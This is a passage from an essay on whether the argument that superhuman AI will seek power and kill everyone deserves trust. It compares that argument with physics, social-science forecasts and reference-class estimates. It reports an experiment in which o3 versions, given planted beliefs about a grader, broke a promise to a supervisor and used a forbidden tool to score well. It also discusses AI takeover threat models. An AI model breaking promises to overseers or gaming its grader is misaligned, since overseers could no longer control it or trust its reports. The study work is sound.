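Part of the case for the first step is mathematical. Suppose a man will pay a penny to swap a pear for a banana, a penny to swap a banana for an apple, and a penny to swap an apple for a pear. A trader can take him through all three swaps, leaving him with a pear again and three pennies poorer, and then repeat the process. People with consistent preferences can't be exploited this way. Under some further assumptions, they act as if they gave every outcome a score and chose the option with the highest average score, which economists call maximizing expected utility. An AI system with inconsistent preferences might therefore have a reason to make them consistent,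 and would then pursue its goals more single-mindedly.

The famous predictions of physics came with equations, numbers and a background theory that had passed earlier tests. In 1915 Einstein calculated that starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree and twice the value calculated from Newton's theory. Astronomers photographed stars near the sun during the 1919 eclipse, and their two main results were 1.61 and 1.98 arcseconds. The argument about AI has no equation for how capable a system must be before it seeks power, or for how strongly it will seek it.

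### The case for comparing AI arguments with social science

Some critics liken the AI argument to Marxism, another elaborate and consistent theory that clever people refined for decades. They suspect that people who reason step by step forget to multiply the probabilities of the steps. If three independent premises each have a 70% chance of being true, and the conclusion has an 80% chance of following from them, the chance that the argument is sound is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 27%. Someone who finds every step likely may be much more confident in the argument than that.

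Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In late 2021 he and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, debated whether there was good reason to trust expected utility theory, which underlies that argument. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. He thought that a theory with such strong implications for things nobody can check should also reveal something about things people can check.

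Yudkowsky replied that most of the theory's predictions are too familiar to impress anyone. For example, it predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, he will look for another. Ngo answered that any theory can predict what is already familiar, and that people have often been misled by how neatly a theory fits facts they already know. In a later conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Yudkowsky could not think of any such predictions, and said that his view of the future did not imply he should be able to make them.

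Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats AI as the latest in a series of technologies that people expected to destroy civilization. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air raids. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, but civilization survived. Later generations feared worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, pollution and global warming. Landau-Taylor thinks the recurring mistake is to show that a disaster is possible in principle and then leap to the claim that it will happen soon. But he accepts that technology keeps getting more destructive and that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

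Those seven earlier alarms are weaker evidence than they seem. If each had carried a 10% risk of ending civilization, there would still have been a 48% chance of surviving all seven. People also acted on some of the warnings, for example by cutting pollution. And the record could not include an alarm that came true, because nobody would be left to write about it.

Another criticism is that believers in these arguments can dismiss any comparison by saying that AI is different. If a critic points out that past technologies took decades to spread, or that clever people do not usually seize power, believers answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around whatever slowed or restrained the others. No observation of existing systems could then count against their view. The criticism is fair when believers never say what would change their minds. But AI does differ in some important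 ways. Electricity never showed signs of being able to do a scientist's job, so its history is weak evidence about whether AI will.

### The case against the comparison

Yudkowsky thinks a few very simple ideas apply far beyond the cases that suggested them, and that people who have never worked with such ideas mistake them for slogans like "capitalism is responsible for everything". Human brains evolved for life on the savanna, yet they also enabled people to fly to the moon. In his view, whatever makes planning work is simple enough to carry over to new problems, and so to new kinds of mind.

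He claims less certainty about AI than he would about physics. He told Ngo that if the question were about thermodynamics, he would say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate. He says only that the situation with AI looks bad and that people should watch for a "miracle", an unexpected development that saves them. Yet he put the chance of one below 10%, which is a very confident forecast for a theory that he admits lacks detailed advance predictions.

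He has also compared expected utility to calculus, which is mathematics and not a theory about the world. People who apply calculus to the planets need to check that it can describe how planets move, but they don't ask for a record of its past predictions. This is a good answer to Ngo, but anyone who gives it must then defend the auxiliary assumption that AI systems will behave enough like maximizers of expected utility for the mathematics to apply.

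Grace doubts that assumption. She points out that exact maximization requires more computation than any physical system can do, so every real system falls short of it, and the open question is by how much. A thermostat, for example, pursues a temperature without trying to acquire resources. The argument for disaster establishes what Mill called a tendency. The pressures towards single-minded pursuit of goals are finite, and nobody has measured how strong they are or how single-minded a system would have to be to cause a disaster.

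One of Yudkowsky's defenders predicted that a bacterium that can turn chemical A into B, and B back into A, would not run both reactions at once, because that would waste energy. Biologists could test this. Even if it holds, it may not apply to AI, because natural selection has been removing waste from bacteria for billions of years and AI training may be much less thorough.

Other defenders say that a strong enough argument makes the record of similar arguments irrelevant. This is true in principle. Most announced proofs of famous conjectures are wrong, but a mathematician who has checked every line of a proof can ignore that record. Nobody can check the AI argument this way, however, and people who have studied it for years still disagree, so an outsider has to give some weight to how similar arguments have fared.

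Multiplying the steps can also mislead. The 27% figure assumes that the premises are independent. If one mistaken idea would make all three false, the chance that all three are true could be as high as 70%, compared with 34% if they are independent. Several routes may also lead to the same outcome. In Grace's version, AI systems could take control suddenly or gradually. If each route has an 80% chance of working, independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 96%, which raises the total from 27% to 33%. The gain is small because both routes need the same three premises. Three routes that shared no premises, each with a 27% chance, would bring the total to 62%.

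Yudkowsky's own record shows a second way a forecast can fail. In 2008 he argued with the economist Robin Hanson that AI would become powerful by improving its own design. Instead, companies first made AI powerful by training it on far more computers. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that it had depended on the unstated premise that nothing else would make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that if he was wrong about other things, he might well be wrong in a similar way.

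### No reference class, or too many

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both comparisons in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases or a reliable theory, and that neither exists for human extinction caused by AI. They contrast this with the risk from an asteroid larger than any on record, which astronomers can estimate because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as size increases.

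Some writers argue that a forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory to work from can only guess. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

A good record on other questions does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling them apart by Brier score with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts. They use this to argue that estimates of AI risk may be too high without anyone noticing. But nobody would survive extinction to score an estimate that was too low, so their argument is a reason to distrust an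 estimate of 0.38% as well as one of 3%.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, takes the opposite approach and collects as many reference classes as he can. For each class, he takes a weighted average of several estimates. He calls the exercise rough and advises readers to treat the results as a starting point.

| Reference class | What he estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A new species far more intelligent than the rest | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
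| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | Chance of killing everyone | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

No invention has killed everyone, so the estimate for inventions depends heavily on a statistical assumption. His method starts as if half an extinction had already happened in one trial. After seven inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is 0.5/8, or about 6%. After eighty, it is 0.6%. The estimate also depends, then, on how many inventions seemed threatening enough to count.

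Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the reference classes. He finds a larger effect short of extinction, with AI controlling between 5% and 60% of the resources people now have. Critics say that such exercises end in "reference-class tennis", with each side citing the class it prefers. He replies that the list at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. The people most worried about AI, for example, rely heavily on what humans did to other animals.

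### How the AI argument compares with forecasts that held

Careful versions of the argument concern only what will happen if companies build superhuman systems with methods like today's. But it is still doubtful whether such systems would seek power. Companies might build them and find that they do not, just as China became rich and stayed a dictatorship.

Each of the three steps contains several others. The second, for example, assumes that people cannot specify good goals, that training will not produce them anyway, and that small errors would be disastrous. Grace questions all three assumptions.

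The argument about advanced AI has no equivalent of Sharpe's arithmetic. The closest is the claim that more resources help with almost any goal, which is nearly true by definition. A forecast also requires the premise that the system will act on that fact consistently over a long period, which is much harder to check than the investors' costs that Sharpe had to add.

People have seen parts of the mechanism at work. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, but people now use contraception. A process that selects for one thing can therefore produce minds that want another. Evolution is only one case, though, and AI training differs from it in many ways. Yudkowsky himself counts only two major examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings.

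Like many of the social forecasts, the argument that advanced AI will end badly gives a direction but no date, and Yudkowsky declines to say when he expects disaster. Its defenders mean that nobody now knows how to align a superhuman system, though they sometimes make it sound as if alignment were impossible. Their claim is closer to the Paddocks' claim that nobody could raise harvests in time than to the law against perpetual motion. The forecast might also defeat itself, because warnings give researchers a reason to look for a solution.

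On most of these features the AI argument is closer to the social-science forecasts than to Einstein's.

### Testing the argument on real systems

AI researchers can train the same system in two ways and compare the results, which gives them an advantage over Mill's theorists, who could not experiment on nations.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested a prediction about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Doing what the grader rewards earns a high score on almost any task, so several theorists had expected longer training to produce models that do this even when their developers want something else.

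Ordinary behavior cannot reveal this, because graders usually reward what developers want. The researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The researchers ran this test on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and counted how often each broke the promise.

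| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

They found the same pattern when the documents covered trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preferences grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and European law changed much less. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

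This is a success for the theory because the result could have gone the other way. But it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The prediction was also not completely blind, since researchers had already seen models in the same run reason more about graders as training went on. Some independent support comes from another group, which trained two other models in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. Both became more sensitive to the grader, one much more than the other.

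The result supports part of the second step, that training can produce a model that pursues something its developers did not intend, but it provides little evidence about the other two. A model that breaks a promise to pass a test is not gathering resources or planning for the long term, and the experiment did not distinguish models that pursue approval for its own sake from models that use it to get something else. The late version was also very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so developers might control such a model as long as they can grade it well, though Højmark and colleagues worry about what happens when nobody can grade it well.

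*Physics of RL*, a post on reinforcement learning, is an attempt to give such predictions a form closer to those of physics. It uses a simplified mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to prevail, and the boundary between the conditions where it does and doesn't prevail is close to a straight line on a logarithmic graph. If real training runs produced the same line, the theory would pass a much harder test than predicting only the direction of the effect.

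People also disagree about whether today's models are relevant. A LessWrong forum discussion, *another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, includes the view that current models are not the kind of system the argument describes, and that the labs see this as a failure they are trying to fix. If so, good behavior in today's models is not reassuring, and people who hold this view also cannot count bad behavior as strong evidence for the argument.

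Yudkowsky's incidental forecasts have done poorly. In 2021 he told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialized self-driving cars. Waymo was already selling driverless rides around Phoenix, and now does so in many cities. He also doubted that developers could reach human-level performance just by enlarging models like GPT-3. Later models of that type have proved famous conjectures in mathematics, although developers also used reinforcement learning to improve them. These forecasts were mostly about the route to advanced AI rather than its dangers, so they count against his judgment of details more than against the three steps.

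### Reassuring theories and base rates

Theories that predict a good outcome need the same examination. Grace suggests that AI might learn human values about as well as it learns what faces look like. Programs that generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose, so perhaps a trained system would not leave out anything essential about what people want. This is also a general argument without numbers, and nobody knows how closely the learned values would need to match human ones. The o3 experiment also suggests that learning what people want may not be enough. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a vivid example, the model recalled that leadership wanted honesty, considered how the grader would score it, and broke its promise.

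Grace also wrote in 2022 that if market forces favored safe, passive systems, customers would mostly want programs that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture. Since then, companies have competed to sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own. So far that reassuring forecast has failed, though many of these agents may still be much less single-minded than the systems in the argument.

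People who try to avoid theory by extrapolating from the fact that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe are still relying on a theory. Yudkowsky shows this in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* with a story about a fraudulent investment scheme. Its spokesman points out that every past investor who withdrew got back 144% after two years, and dismisses all doubts as mere theory. His claim that the next investors will do as well is also a theory, because it assumes that whatever produced the past payments will continue. However, investors distrust such schemes largely because they know of many that collapsed, and there is no comparable reference class of superhuman AI systems.

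Forecasters who specialize in base rates have done badly on AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Yudkowsky, a theorist, had put the chance of the Olympiad result at 16% or more in 2021, so he did better than both groups on that question, though he also thought it unlikely. Four related questions are too few to show who forecasts AI better, and underestimating progress does not prove that someone has underestimated danger. But these results weaken the case for relying on superforecasters' low estimates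 of the risk.

Some prominent forecasters of advanced AI have recently moved their dates closer, whereas Samuelson kept pushing back the date when he expected the Soviet Union to overtake America. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project judges that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a great deal. Before this update, none of its authors had given such AI more than an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

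In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect rapid progress and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and expect people and organizations to set the pace of AI's effects. The two forecasts will soon be easier to compare because the first has a date. Neither tests whether a superhuman system would seek power.

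### How much the choice of comparison matters

Freitas-Groff's figures show how much the choice of weights can change an estimate of the probability of extinction. Putting 70% of the weight on intelligent species, 20% on inventions and 10% on known threats gives 5.5%. Swapping the weights on species and known threats gives 1.5%.

The choice between physics and social science can matter much more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that predictions from well-tested physics come true 90% of the time, famous forecasts from social theory 25% of the time, and predictions of technological apocalypse 5% of the time. The table shows the starting probability that the AI argument is right under three ways of weighting these track records. The last column shows the probability after taking into account evidence from real AI systems that is three times as likely if the argument is right as if it is wrong.

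| Physics | Social theory | Apocalypses | Starting probability | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 62% | 83% |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 26% | 51% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 11% | 27% |

Changing the weights moves the starting probability by about 50 percentage points, while the evidence changes no reader's probability by more than 25. To raise the probability of the reader in the last row to the first reader's starting point, the evidence would have to be about 13 times as likely if the argument is right as if it is wrong. Højmark and colleagues' experiment bears on only one of the three steps, so it is unlikely to provide evidence that strong by itself.
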